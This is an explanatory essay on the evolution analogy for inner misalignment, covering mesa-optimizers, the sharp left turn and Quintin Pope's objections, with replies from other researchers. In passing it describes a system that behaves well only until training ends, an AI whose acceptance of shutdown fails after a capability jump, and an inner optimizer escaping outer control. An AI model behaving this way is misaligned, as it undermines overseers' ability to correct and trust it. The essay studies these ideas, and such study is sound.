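# The evolution analogy for inner misalignment and Quintin Pope's objections to it

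## The argument that human evolution shows how training can go wrong

The evolution analogy is an argument in AI safety that compares training an AI system with the natural selection that produced humans. Natural selection favored genes whose carriers reproduced more. But humans want food, sex, company, music and many other things, and when they invented contraception, they used it to have sex without having children. Some AI researchers take this as a warning that an AI trained on one objective could end up pursuing another. Critics, including the AI researcher Quintin Pope, answer that AI training differs from evolution in the ways that matter, so the human case is a poor guide.

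The worry starts with how developers train neural networks. They choose a numerical measure of error, called the loss, and let a training procedure adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. They don't write out step by step what the network should do. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small sample of data, computes how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error on that sample, and makes the change. It then repeats this with other samples, often millions of times. SGD moves the weights toward values that score well on the samples, but it doesn't copy the objective into the network, and a good score on the samples doesn't guarantee that the network will behave as intended in other situations.

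Much of the vocabulary for describing how training can go wrong comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search was done by its designer and not by the cap itself. SGD is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If it finds a network that itself runs a search, for example by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the best, then SGD is called the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is used as the opposite of *meta*, meaning "below" instead of "above").

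The base optimizer and the mesa-optimizer each have their own objective. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever SGD found that performed well in training. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the two objectives. It is a separate problem from choosing a bad base objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the outer alignment problem.

Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward in those mazes, so training doesn't favor either one. The two behave differently if they are later placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. Such a change between the situations a system trained on and those it later meets is called a distribution shift. The agent that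 seeks red things still navigates the maze well, but it goes to the red objects instead of the doors.

The paper's second example of this structure is evolution. Natural selection is the base optimizer, and its objective is, to a first approximation, inclusive genetic fitness, meaning an organism's success in passing on its genes, including copies passed on through relatives it helps. Most organisms are not mesa-optimizers on this scheme. A plant, for example, just carries out heuristics that selection built in. Human brains are mesa-optimizers because they search, which is also why people can do things that none of their ancestors did, such as building computers. But hardly anyone searches for ways to make their own gene variants more common, so people can do very badly by evolution's measure when they act in new ways, as in the paper's example of deciding not to have children.

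Contraception makes the mechanism easier to see. Selection acts on what organisms do, and among early humans, wanting sex and wanting descendants led to much the same behavior, just as wanting red things and wanting doors did in the maze. Early humans also could not have wanted fitness as such. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the contraception example years before the mesa-optimizer vocabulary existed, and his *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) points out that no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century. People also have no instinctive revulsion toward condoms, so when reliable contraception let them have sex without having children, a great many did.

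### From illustration to evidence

In a footnote to their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues write that the real situation with evolution is more complicated and that they do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)", so it serves as an illustration of inner misalignment and as modest evidence that such misalignment can happen. They leave the careful arguing to later sections. They also chose new vocabulary partly to avoid the anthropomorphic overtones of "optimization daemons", an earlier term that came out of discussions about humans and evolution.

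Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, puts far more weight on the evolution analogy. The essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human competence or more, will kill everyone. In point 16, Yudkowsky argues that even very hard training on an exact loss function does not produce a system that represents that function internally and keeps pursuing it in new environments. He says this happened in human evolution, the only known case. He also gives a theoretical reason to expect it again, which is that a search with limited resources takes the first solutions it finds that perform well, and those solutions do not contain the training objective.

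In point 15, Yudkowsky describes the rise of modern humans as a takeoff of about 50,000 years, with farming arriving some 40,000 years in. The link between human behavior and fitness survived farming but broke later, during a burst of technology that was very fast compared with natural selection. By then people were also reflecting on themselves more and taking more of their behavior from culture. Many of the assumptions that had kept behavior in line with fitness failed at about the same time. He expects a sharp gain in an AI's abilities to cause a similar failure in whatever had kept the AI in line. He also anticipates the objection that gradient descent is a different sort of process, with less of an information bottleneck. He answers that people who say this give weight to cases in which no general intelligence emerged and discount the one case in which it did.

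MIRI's Nate Soares turned the point about timing into a prediction he calls the sharp left turn. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) expects that at some stage an AI will begin to generalize far outside its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. It need not have trained on its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He expects that "in the same stroke" its alignment will turn out to be shallow.

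Soares's "central analogy" is human evolution. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, not for the sake of fitness, which they could not reason about. Humans can reason about fitness, but they did not make it their reason for eating, and they would fight anyone who tried to make them give up good food and calculate fitness instead. To show the same problem in AI, Soares invents a company, OpenMind, that trains its systems to let operators remove them from games, to leave the landscape in Minecraft unmined, and to give good answers to moral dilemmas. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the system still thinks more accurately because of its training, but the training that made it accept shutdown stops working.

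Yudkowsky and Soares give nearly the same explanation for why the two kinds of training should fare so differently, and it does not strictly need evolution. They argue that a system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, and further training corrects those beliefs. Many different tasks therefore push a system toward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking, which Soares compares to a well that systems slide into. The goal those habits serve is not constrained in this way, because a goal that matches the loss on every training example produces no error for training to correct, even if it departs from the loss everywhere else. *AGI Ruin* sums this up in the slogan that capabilities generalize further than alignment, with humans on the moon as the example. Yudkowsky and Soares later presented the evolutionary argument to general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone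 Dies*.

Soares acknowledges that he is summarizing his position more than arguing for it. He also concedes that his model is inconvenient because most of the advance evidence he would expect has already appeared, so people who are skeptical now will probably stay skeptical until it is too late. For instance, a language model that handles moral questions well is not evidence against his view, because he would expect an AI to do that before the turn.

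These writers draw three conclusions from the human case, and each needs more support than the one before it:

- A mismatch between training objective and learned objective is possible. One real instance is enough for this.
- A mismatch is likely. Here one instance is thin. Someone who started with no opinion at all, and who treated evolution and SGD as two draws from the same urn, could go from even odds to two in three by Laplace's rule of succession. Whether they are draws from the same urn is most of what the critics dispute.
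- Alignment fails just when abilities jump. This needs the human mismatch to have come from the jump in human abilities, and it needs an AI's abilities to jump in a similar way.

### Are humans misaligned with evolution?

All three conclusions assume that humans are an instance of the problem. Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, defends that assumption with thought experiments. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that calculates whatever that enjoyment was useful for, and to make you attractive enough to mates to cover any loss. A fitness maximizer would accept. In another, your children could move to silicon bodies and leave their genomes behind. Most parents would still love them. Soares hopes it is uncontroversial that humans aren't fitness maximizers. He separates this from a stronger claim, that the future would not be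 very good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about fitness. He argues that small mismatches grow when a capable system optimizes hard in unfamiliar conditions.

Kaj Sotala thinks the argument starts from a wrong description of evolution. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he imagines breeding moths for a light color. In his example, each copy of the gene variant for lightness leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the variant for darkness leaves 32.5. Those numbers are the variants' fitness. The breeder is optimizing for lightness, and fitness measures how strongly, so it would be odd to say that he is optimizing for fitness. In nature the target can also change. Soot made dark moths better camouflaged in English cities, and cleaner air later reversed the advantage. On this view, selection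 gave humans a set of desires, including a desire for children, and people still have those desires.

Sotala also doubts that contraception broke the link between human desires and reproduction. The desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because a child needs years of care to survive, and people have always limited their families. He cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. He also cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted them, so the other 78% either had children or wanted them. He concludes that, if anything, an AI trained steadily on one target might keep to it better than humans keep to theirs, though he is cautious about reasoning from the analogy in either direction.

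The alignment researcher Leo Gao defended the analogy in the comments on Sotala's post. Gao grants that "fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand and that human drives have not changed, but he says the argument only needs old drives to have new consequences in a new environment. He is most concerned with abstract drives, because they leave the choice of action to reasoning. Curiosity, altruism and fear of death are ancient, yet for almost all of history they did not lead people to eradicate any disease. Then, very suddenly by evolutionary standards, they led people to eradicate smallpox. An observer who had cataloged only human behavior would have thought a new drive had appeared.

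Sotala replied that a trained system's behavior may drift from its target by some unknown amount when conditions change, but he rejected the claim that the human record shows it will drift beyond recognition. Gao answered that the argument needs only the claim Sotala accepts. That seems right if the argument is meant to show that a mismatch is possible. But an unknown amount of drift is weak evidence that a severe mismatch is likely, so the case for that depends mainly on the theoretical reasons.

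In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) estimates that, by evolution's measure, humans have been more than four orders of magnitude more successful than a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence tended to lead species away from reproducing, archaeologists should be finding the ruins of intelligent species that stopped reproducing, and they are not. The forum user dx26 makes a milder version of the point in *dx26's shortform*, arguing that people in modern society still want to eat, stay alive and find mates, and that these motives do a decent job of keeping the species going. dx26 credits Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts with having said something similar.

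A pseudonymous commenter, TekhneMakre, objected that Cannell was counting the wrong thing. Selection promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals, so a gene that helps its carriers but harms the species will spread even if it drives the species extinct. By that measure, people pass up easy gains all the time; few men try to donate sperm, for example. The two did not reach agreement in their dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (TekhneMakre and Cannell, 2023). TekhneMakre held that large populations are a side effect of human power, and that what people want will become clear once they no longer need children or genes to get it. But TekhneMakre also came to doubt that evolution has a utility function, which makes "misaligned with evolution" a strange phrase even for someone who thinks human evolution is a warning about training.

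Much of this dispute arises because people are measuring different things. Soares is describing humans' motives, while Cannell is describing results, and humans can have spread their genes very successfully so far without trying to. Those results offer some reassurance about AI only if similar results would last once the AI was powerful enough not to need us.

Ben Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, raised a different doubt, though he warned that it felt a little sophistic even to him. He thinks that if humans did care only about maximizing their genetic fitness, that would probably be a reason to worry more about AI, because such people would avoid murder only when it didn't increase their fitness. If he is right, the mere fact that people care about other things adds nothing to the case that dangerous mismatches are likely, and it makes more sense to ask how well particular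 traits have carried over to modern conditions. Garfinkel considers violence as an example. Most people find it very hard to kill and will give up a lot to avoid it. But the reluctance gives way under strong enough incentives, and a small minority barely feel it. It also weakens as the method becomes less like anything in the ancestral environment, so killing with a drone strike is easier than killing with a rock. He gives the human case a B-minus as evidence about whether rewarding an AI for nonviolence would make it nonviolent.

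## Pope's objection about values: evolution shaped how humans learn

Quintin Pope accepts that humans don't pursue inclusive genetic fitness, but he thinks AI developers can learn almost nothing from this. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope argues that natural selection shaped human values only indirectly, through how people learn and through their reward circuitry, the innate parts of the brain that reinforce some experiences, such as sweet tastes, and discourage others, such as injury. Each person's values then develop from their own experiences. If you already know someone's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings, knowing that evolution produced the first two doesn't help you further predict what that person will value. Pope concludes that anyone who wants a human comparison for AI training should look at within-lifetime learning, the changes that experience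 makes in one person's brain.

### Genome, connectome and activations

The fullest version of the comparison comes from Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a long reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. He says that every learning process that currently exists, in people, animals or machines, works on three levels:

| Level | What it does | In humans | In AI systems |
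|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores what the system has learned | Connectome (the connections between neurons) | Weights |
| Bottom | Applies that learning to the current situation | Activations (neurons firing) | Activations (numbers computed from the current input) |

The top level stays largely fixed during learning. It determines how the parts connect, what counts as reward and how experience changes the middle level. Natural selection acts at this level because it acts on the genome. Children don't inherit their parents' language, opinions or skills through their genes, so each generation has to learn them again. SGD, by contrast, acts on the weights, where a network's skills and habits are stored. Evolution is therefore the outer part of a bi-level optimization, in which one process adjusts the settings of an inner learning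 process. In ordinary AI training, programmers write the settings and SGD does the learning.

Pope acknowledges that the genome wires a few circuits directly, such as those that regulate the heartbeat and probably the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. He also says he is not describing a blank slate, because genes have a lot of influence over values through reward, even though they don't set those values directly.

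Steven Byrnes drew much the same comparison earlier, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He likens the genome to the code for training a program to play Pac-Man, a human lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the finished player. Nothing in this comparison corresponds to evolution, because engineers write the code. Byrnes expects them to keep writing it, because automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for a person to design, such as image classifiers, whereas a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and rests on a few general principles that people can work out. Byrnes was arguing about how people will build AGI, though, and he thinks there are very difficult inner alignment problems whether or not evolution is the right model. He has no idea which case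 would be safer.

Another version of the analogy compares a language model's long training run to evolution, and what the model works out while reading a prompt to learning within a lifetime. Byrnes admits that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, "sorta" learns from prompts in this way, though he didn't think that kind of learning would be enough for AGI. This version, in which SGD is once again the outer process, fits better the more a model learns while it works.

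James Payor made a more direct objection in the comments on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He pointed out that a network has no separate values module for SGD to adjust. Like evolution, SGD makes whatever small changes improve the results, regardless of how the network achieves them. He expects this to produce messy cognition that later training doesn't clean up. As possible evidence, he cited the difficulty of retraining a language model to fill in missing text in the middle of a passage, which is apparently easy if the model is trained on it from the start. Pope replied that the key difference is the number of levels, because values form within a lifetime and evolution can't intervene during one.

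I think both of them are right about something. SGD can correct a bad habit many times while the habit is still forming, which evolution never could. But SGD can't distinguish between two sets of values that lead to the same behavior in training, however directly it acts on the weights. The agent that sought red things instead of doors had this problem, and Pope's first step doesn't solve it.

### One training run or two?

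Yudkowsky and Soares treat the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as a new environment for the trained system. Pope objects that nobody alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment. Evolution gave people a genome, and each modern brain then learned from scratch on modern data. He therefore describes the human case as a comparison between one system trained in environment A and a fresh copy trained in environment B, whereas the question for AI is how a single system trained in A will act in B. Pope expects two systems with different training data to differ more than one system does across two settings, so he thinks the evolutionary comparison makes AI look less predictable than it is.

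This is right about the connectome, but the reward circuitry does carry over between generations. It evolved where a sweet taste usually meant fruit or honey, and people now shop in supermarkets. So the genome did go through one long training process followed by a change of environment. Its reward function, meaning a rule for scoring behavior, worked less well in the new environment. AI developers can have the same problem if they reuse a reward function that worked for one system to train the next one on harder tasks. The human case is therefore a warning about reusing rewards, but it is much weaker evidence about how a finished network will behave in new situations.

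An adult can also meet a new environment after forming most of their values. The first women to use the contraceptive pill, for example, had grown up without it. Pope says the analogy lacks cases of this kind, but this one doesn't clearly help Yudkowsky. Many of those women already wanted fewer children, or wanted them later, and someone who knew that could have predicted what they would do with the pill. The outcome is surprising only to someone who tried to predict it from genetic fitness. The match with AI is imperfect here too, because adults keep learning from new experiences, while a deployed network may have fixed weights.

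### The missing concept

Pope also argues that evolution had almost no chance of making humans care about genetic fitness. Selection could have favored ancestral humans who valued fitness as such only if some did and others didn't. None did, because nobody had the idea of inclusive genetic fitness, as Yudkowsky himself pointed out in *Thou Art Godshatter*. Selection could only favor reward circuitry that made people value things they could already think about. Pope says it would be an enormous coincidence if that circuitry also made people value fitness once they learned about it. He compares the task to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can only shape the fuselage before takeoff and don't know where the airport is.

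Pope quotes a related point from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Evolution has to specify the brain through DNA, which holds limited information. Early humans couldn't infer from their senses that DNA existed or how their actions affected their fitness, so a brain that aimed at fitness would have needed an innate model of all this, which would take a long description. Food and pain take much less information to specify because they connect directly to what people sense. Hubinger and colleagues write that evolution seems to differ in this respect from machine learning, where SGD sets a network's weights directly.

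The paper's separate argument about computation does extend to AI. People who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out how each ordinary act served that end. A child would avoid stubbing a toe only after realizing that the injury would slightly lower the odds of reproducing twenty years later. Simple stand-ins for the real objective, such as avoiding pain, make this reasoning unnecessary, and the paper suggests that complex training environments may create pressure toward them. The same pressure would apply if a developer's objective were hard to work out from moment to moment.

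Payor objected that ancestral humans did have some sense of how many descendants they had or how powerful their family was, and he says he values some of these things himself. Pope agreed that they had related concepts and said that people are more likely to value those than fitness itself. That fits Pope's account, but it weakens the claim that evolution could not have done better. People presumably varied in how much they cared about having many surviving descendants, and selection could have made that desire much stronger than it is.

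In the comments on Pope's 2022 post, machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose offered one explanation for why evolution didn't make people value fitness itself. Belrose argued that differences in fitness show up too slowly and too rarely for a brain to learn from them. Sex, food, love and revenge give people frequent feedback within their own lives, so evolution could instill those values fairly reliably. Belrose took this as a sign that alignment should be easy, as long as developers pick goals of that kind. Wei Dai, who has written about AI alignment for many years, was less optimistic. To Dai, the lesson looked like "if alignment is too hard, lower your aim", because evolution only hit targets that were easy and good enough. It also had millions or billions of attempts, with little chance that any one of them would cause a global catastrophe.

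Pope expects AI to have the missing concept, because a system that learns from human writing will presumably have some idea of human values while training is still shaping it. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said language models do most of their learning by predicting text, and a little reinforcement learning then directs what they have learned. If so, they learn the concepts before they receive most of the reward.

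But a system can have a concept without valuing it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a system that adopts the training objective as its own and one that merely models it, as it models other facts about the world. The second kind might even use its model to behave well until training ends. Modern humans are a weak test of the AI case, though they are sometimes offered as proof that understanding an objective isn't enough. Biology students learn about genetic fitness and carry on as before, but they meet the idea after years of reward have shaped what they want, and nothing in their brains rewards them for acting on it. An AI could learn the concept early and be rewarded for acting on it. Whether it would then care about the concept depends on how reward turns into values.

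### Ice cream and shard theory

Pope's answer is shard theory, which he developed with Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes a person's values as many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in certain contexts. Suppose you tell a joke and a friend smiles. Your reward circuitry responds, and your brain assigns credit to the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend. Those thoughts then become more likely in similar situations. With enough repetition, you develop a shard that pushes you toward friendship when friends are around.

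This is also why Pope thinks the missing concept matters so much. Reward can strengthen only the thoughts a person has. Turner told him privately that someone who never thinks about reproductive fitness can never form a shard around it.

Pope works through the example of ice cream, which Yudkowsky had used in the interview. Yudkowsky said that evolution built people to want things like strawberries, honey and cooked gazelle, and that ice cream then came along and suited their taste buds better than anything in the ancestral environment. Pope thinks this isn't mysterious. Ancestors who ate foods rich in sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children, so selection favored brains that found such foods rewarding. When a modern child eats ice cream, the same circuitry responds, and the child becomes more inclined to seek out ice cream. Companies can make money from foods that produce strong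 preferences, so they make more of them. In his account, people come to like the foods they get reward for eating, whether gazelle or ice cream, and no system trained to like gazelle switches to something else.

Pope's lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". A person who got no reward from ice cream would not become more inclined to eat it. He doesn't claim this is easy, especially since modern systems often learn from reward functions whose exact details even their creators don't know. But he argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can explain the failure, so the example doesn't show that alignment needs a whole new approach.

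Several commenters on *My Objections* challenge this lesson. One asked whether the proposal was simply to use the true reward function. They thought Pope's story was basically the one Yudkowsky would tell, except that it passed over a difficulty. In the ancestral environment, "likes nutritious food" and "likes sugar, fat and salt together" led to nearly the same meals. Someone who wanted the first could communicate it only through examples, and might not think to include one that ruled out the second. Another commenter said that a bad action may never come up in training, so there would be no reward to withhold.

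In a later post, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that rewards are hard to choose. A reward function can respond only to the lies it detects, so punishing an AI for lying is in practice the same as punishing it for getting caught, which sounds like a bad idea. He says that nobody knows the right reward function for a powerful AI of this type, and he expects the wrong one to produce an AI that doesn't care whether people live or die.

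These replies don't refute Pope's explanation of ice cream, which I think is a good one. But if the brain's reward is the base objective, a person who learns to love ice cream has learned what the reward reinforced, and the mistake was in the reward. That would still be an alignment problem, but an outer one. Inner misalignment looks more like the maze agent, which was never rewarded for going to a red object that wasn't a door and would go to one anyway. Taking care not to reward bad actions would not have prevented that, unless someone had thought to put blue doors and other red objects in the training mazes.

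### How much weight should human learning get?

In 2022, Pope roughly estimated how much weight to give each kind of evidence when predicting how an AI's training relates to its values. He gave about 60% to human learning, 4% to evolution, and 36% to everything else, including economics, politics, microbial ecology, game theory and machine-learning results. He called the estimate "not very deeply considered". In a later edit, he said he had since learned more about deep learning theory and the kinds of solutions that training tends to favor, and had shifted a lot of weight toward current machine-learning results.

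Pope favors human learning as evidence partly because there are far more examples of it. Humans evolved once, but billions of people have each learned their values with somewhat different brains and experiences. Researchers can also study people now instead of guessing about conditions hundreds of thousands of years ago. Pope concedes that humans cover only a tiny part of the space of possible minds, but says that evolution's single run covers even less.

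The billions of human cases are less independent than they sound, since everyone has nearly the same reward circuitry. Two commenters also thought Pope had defined the evolutionary evidence too narrowly. Oliver Sourbut suggested counting what evolution did to the values of other animals. A commenter called wolajacy argued that evolution spans a much wider range of mental ability than human learning does, so it may be more informative about an AI far more capable than people. That seems to me the best reason to give evolution more than 4%, although it is more relevant to what happens as abilities grow than to how values first form.

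People are misaligned with their own reward circuitry, and Pope doesn't claim otherwise. He imagines a button that would give you as much reward as your brain can register but would also kill a family member you love. Most people wouldn't press it, because they would act on values they had already formed. This is inner misalignment if the brain's reward is treated as the training objective. A commenter on *My Objections* used this point to dispute Yudkowsky's claim that evolution is the only known case of inner misalignment, since on this view the same kind of mismatch has happened billions of times.

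Pope therefore partly agrees with Yudkowsky. He thinks that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximizing that objective. For example, the human brain constantly learns to predict what it will see next, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make the predictions easier. He later said that he had overclaimed a bit about humans, since people can come to dislike unpredictable surroundings, but he kept the main point. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how strange the resulting values will be. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without them, and Pope doubts that giving that person great power would change this. He thinks you can predict a good deal about people's values from what they have found rewarding, even though they don't value reward itself. This is reassuring for AI if developers know what they are rewarding.

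Wei Dai raised the problem of values that nobody can define yet. Pope had written that people tend to value things they can easily form concepts of. But many people, including Dai, value philosophy and doing what is right, and even professional philosophers disagree about what those are. Dai asked how a developer would make sure that an AI learns to value the correct idea of rightness if there are many competing ones.

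Pope's approach in the AXRP interview is a partial answer. He wants AIs to form values by a process as close as possible to the human one, because that might reproduce parts of human values that nobody has thought to specify. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph captures the image more exactly, but a person who paints a copy may also reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint without listing them in advance.

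How far this helps depends on how much of the human process an AI shares. Flow, a commenter on Pope's 2022 post, asked about a snake with human-level intelligence that grows up in human society and attends chemistry class. Pope said it would probably come to value very different things because it wouldn't have human-like reward circuitry. Flow replied that in that case evolution had made all the difference for the snake. An AI doesn't inherit human reward circuitry either. It may learn from human writing, as the snake would at school, but its developers have to supply the rewards.

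## Pope's objection about sudden gains: culture explains the human case

Pope's other objection is about timing. Soares's sharp left turn requires a sudden jump in an AI's abilities, and the rapid rise of modern humans looks like a precedent. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) accepts that human abilities took off, but attributes this to a cause that he thinks AI developers have no reason to recreate. The essay won one of two $50,000 first prizes, out of 135 entries, in an Open Philanthropy contest for arguments that might change the funder's views about AI.

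### How much learning death erased

Animals learn throughout their lives, but in Pope's account almost all of that learning disappears when they die. The next generation inherits only genes, which natural selection has changed very slightly. Humans, however, also pass some of what they learn to their children through culture, so each generation starts with better material to learn from than the last.

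Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 631 million seconds. A brain therefore makes about 1.26 billion updates in the time that evolution makes one. If one part in 10,000 of that learning becomes a lasting part of culture, culture gains the equivalent of about 126,000 updates per generation, which Pope rounds to 100,000.

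The one in 10,000 is a guess, and the answer scales directly with it:

| Share of learning that lasts | Speed of culture relative to genetic change |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12.6 million times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 times |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.3 times |

The calculation also assumes that one brain update carries as much information as one generation of selection. Pope thinks a brain update probably carries more, because the brain is a stronger optimizer. But it could easily carry less, since a generation of selection reflects the births and deaths of a whole population, while many brain updates record trivial details, such as where someone left their shoes. Much of what a child learns, such as language, is already in the culture and adds nothing new to it. If a generation of selection carried as much information as 1,000 brain updates, Pope's figure would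 fall from 126,000 to 126. Culture would still be far ahead, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

The figure fits early humans poorly. At 126,000 times the speed of genetic change, one generation of culture would match 2.5 million years of evolution. Yet early humans made much the same kind of stone hand axe for over a million years, so for most of that time they must have kept only a tiny share of what each generation newly learned. Pope's arithmetic shows how much people stood to gain from keeping more of it, but not why they began to do so when they did.

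### Why Pope expects no repeat

In Pope's account, individual brains improved smoothly as they grew and became more efficient, and the sudden gains came from knowledge accumulating across generations. He thinks the smooth improvement in brains is the right comparison for what happens when developers make a model larger.

AI developers don't have the same bottleneck. They put most of their computing power into one large run and keep the resulting weights, rather than training billions of learners, deleting them all, and then slightly adjusting the training code. Pope doubts that all the tuning OpenAI did for GPT-4 used as much compute as the final training run. Developers start each new model from scratch, but he says this wastes relatively little, since each one uses several times more compute than the last. For example, if every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier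 models together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest.

Pope says that to get a sharp left turn for the same reasons humans had one, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create an obvious inner optimizer whose own training objective makes no mention of human values. In the human case this is the brain, whose reward circuitry makes no mention of genetic fitness.
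2. Give the inner optimizer billions of times more optimization power than the outer one.
3. Let it run with no supervision or intervention from the outer optimizer, just as evolution can't step in when a person starts learning the wrong thing.

He considers this a terrible plan even for someone who cares only about capabilities. As evidence, he cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that used 10 to 40 times more compute in its inner loop than in its outer loop. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

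Pope then goes much further, arguing that if we understand why human abilities took off, and that mechanism doesn't apply to AI, there is no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. He imagines a car company called EVO-Inc. whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators discover that insane space clowns run the company and have fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers still have to worry about fuel tanks exploding, but they can't learn anything about that risk from EVO-Inc.'s record.

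### Other animals also pass things on

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Many animals pass information to their young without genes, for example through teaching, imitation or changes to the environment such as beaver dams. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another monkey do the same. Kulveit argues that parents could pass a lot of information to their young through these neurons. If so many species already had ways around the genetic bottleneck, it would be odd for such a large advantage to have gone unused.

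Kulveit offers a different account, in which culture became a second evolutionary process. Once ideas and practices spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, they could vary and compete as genes do, but much more quickly. This process led to the use of fire, symbolic language and trade. It might have begun when someone stumbled on the right starting idea, long after brains had become able to pass such ideas on. In that case, progress could have jumped without any change in how much people could pass on.

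Pope replied that the channels other animals use to teach their young are already full, so the amount they pass on doesn't grow from one generation to the next. Suppose genes add *g* units of useful information per generation. After *n* generations, a species with a full channel has *gn + c*, where *c* is the fixed amount passed on by teaching. A species whose culture also grows by *k* units per generation has *(g + k)n*, so it progresses faster. A commenter on Kulveit's post similarly said that animals mostly pass on knowledge without improving it.

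This answers the point about beavers and monkeys, but it doesn't explain why the human channel became open-ended. Pope said explaining this wasn't the purpose of his essay. He needs only the weaker claim that a large stock of wasted learning was necessary for the human takeoff, even if other things were necessary too. If AI training has no comparable waste, it can't produce the same kind of jump.

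The main issue is then how much AI training wastes, and Kulveit thinks it wastes a lot. If you explained something new to GPT-4 and then opened a new chat, it would have forgotten what you said. This is a small version of the loss that Pope attributes to death, although developers can save conversations and train on them. Pope has noted that brains learn from far less data than GPT-4 needed, so designs that need much less data must be possible. An AI developer who found one might make very rapid progress. Pope is probably right that nobody will find a hidden billionfold gain, but a hundredfold or thousandfold gain could still be dangerous.

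### Can an explained case still be evidence?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Pope's standard of evidence. He says that if we had to discard every historical comparison whose mechanism we understood but couldn't find in the new case, we would have almost none left. He also argues that if human abilities had instead grown steadily over millions of years, and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, a sharp left turn in AI would surely seem less likely. He concludes that the history we actually have must make one seem at least somewhat more likely.

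Pope made his argument in terms of probability. Soares thinks some general feature of optimization causes sharp left turns. If a human takeoff was nearly certain with such a feature and nearly impossible without it, then the takeoff is strong evidence that the feature exists. But Pope thinks culture was enough to make the takeoff nearly certain either way, so it doesn't help determine whether the feature exists. He says Mowshowitz's alternative history is close to impossible and would contradict almost all of Pope's models of how optimizers gain abilities.

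Both arguments are valid, and the difference between them is how sure you are of Pope's explanation. Suppose you start at even odds on whether the general feature exists, give Pope's explanation a 70% chance of being right, and accept the probabilities he attributes to Soares if it's wrong. The takeoff then had a probability of about 1 if the feature exists and 0.7 if it doesn't, so your estimate that it exists rises from 50% to 59%. At 95% confidence in Pope's explanation, it rises only to 51%. "No evidence" is therefore an overstatement, particularly given the gaps Kulveit found. But if you find Pope's account mostly convincing, the human takeoff is only weak evidence for the general feature.

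Mowshowitz also thinks the three conditions are too strict, because an inner optimizer could be dangerous even if nobody created it deliberately. It would need only enough power to escape the outer process's control, not billions of times more power than that process. Pope answered that the list covers only sharp left turns with the same cause as the human one. That is a fair defense, but it also means a developer could avoid all three conditions and still get a sharp left turn from another cause.

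### Selecting ideas as well as passing them on

Steven Byrnes argued in January 2025 that passing on ideas explains only part of human progress. A tribe could teach its children every idea anyone had ever had and still make no progress, because most new ideas are bad. People also have to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. In 2023, Byrnes had commented that the language models of the time, unlike people and the game-playing program AlphaZero, couldn't learn on their own in this way, but he expected later models to do so.

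Pope's own description of such learning depends heavily on selection. A model produces many answers, and a test picks out the better ones. Developers train the model on those, and the improved model produces a new batch. This can continue as long as the test identifies better answers. The test stays reliable in chess, where the rules determine who won, and in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof. In most other fields, Pope expects the test's scores to eventually stop matching the answers' real quality.

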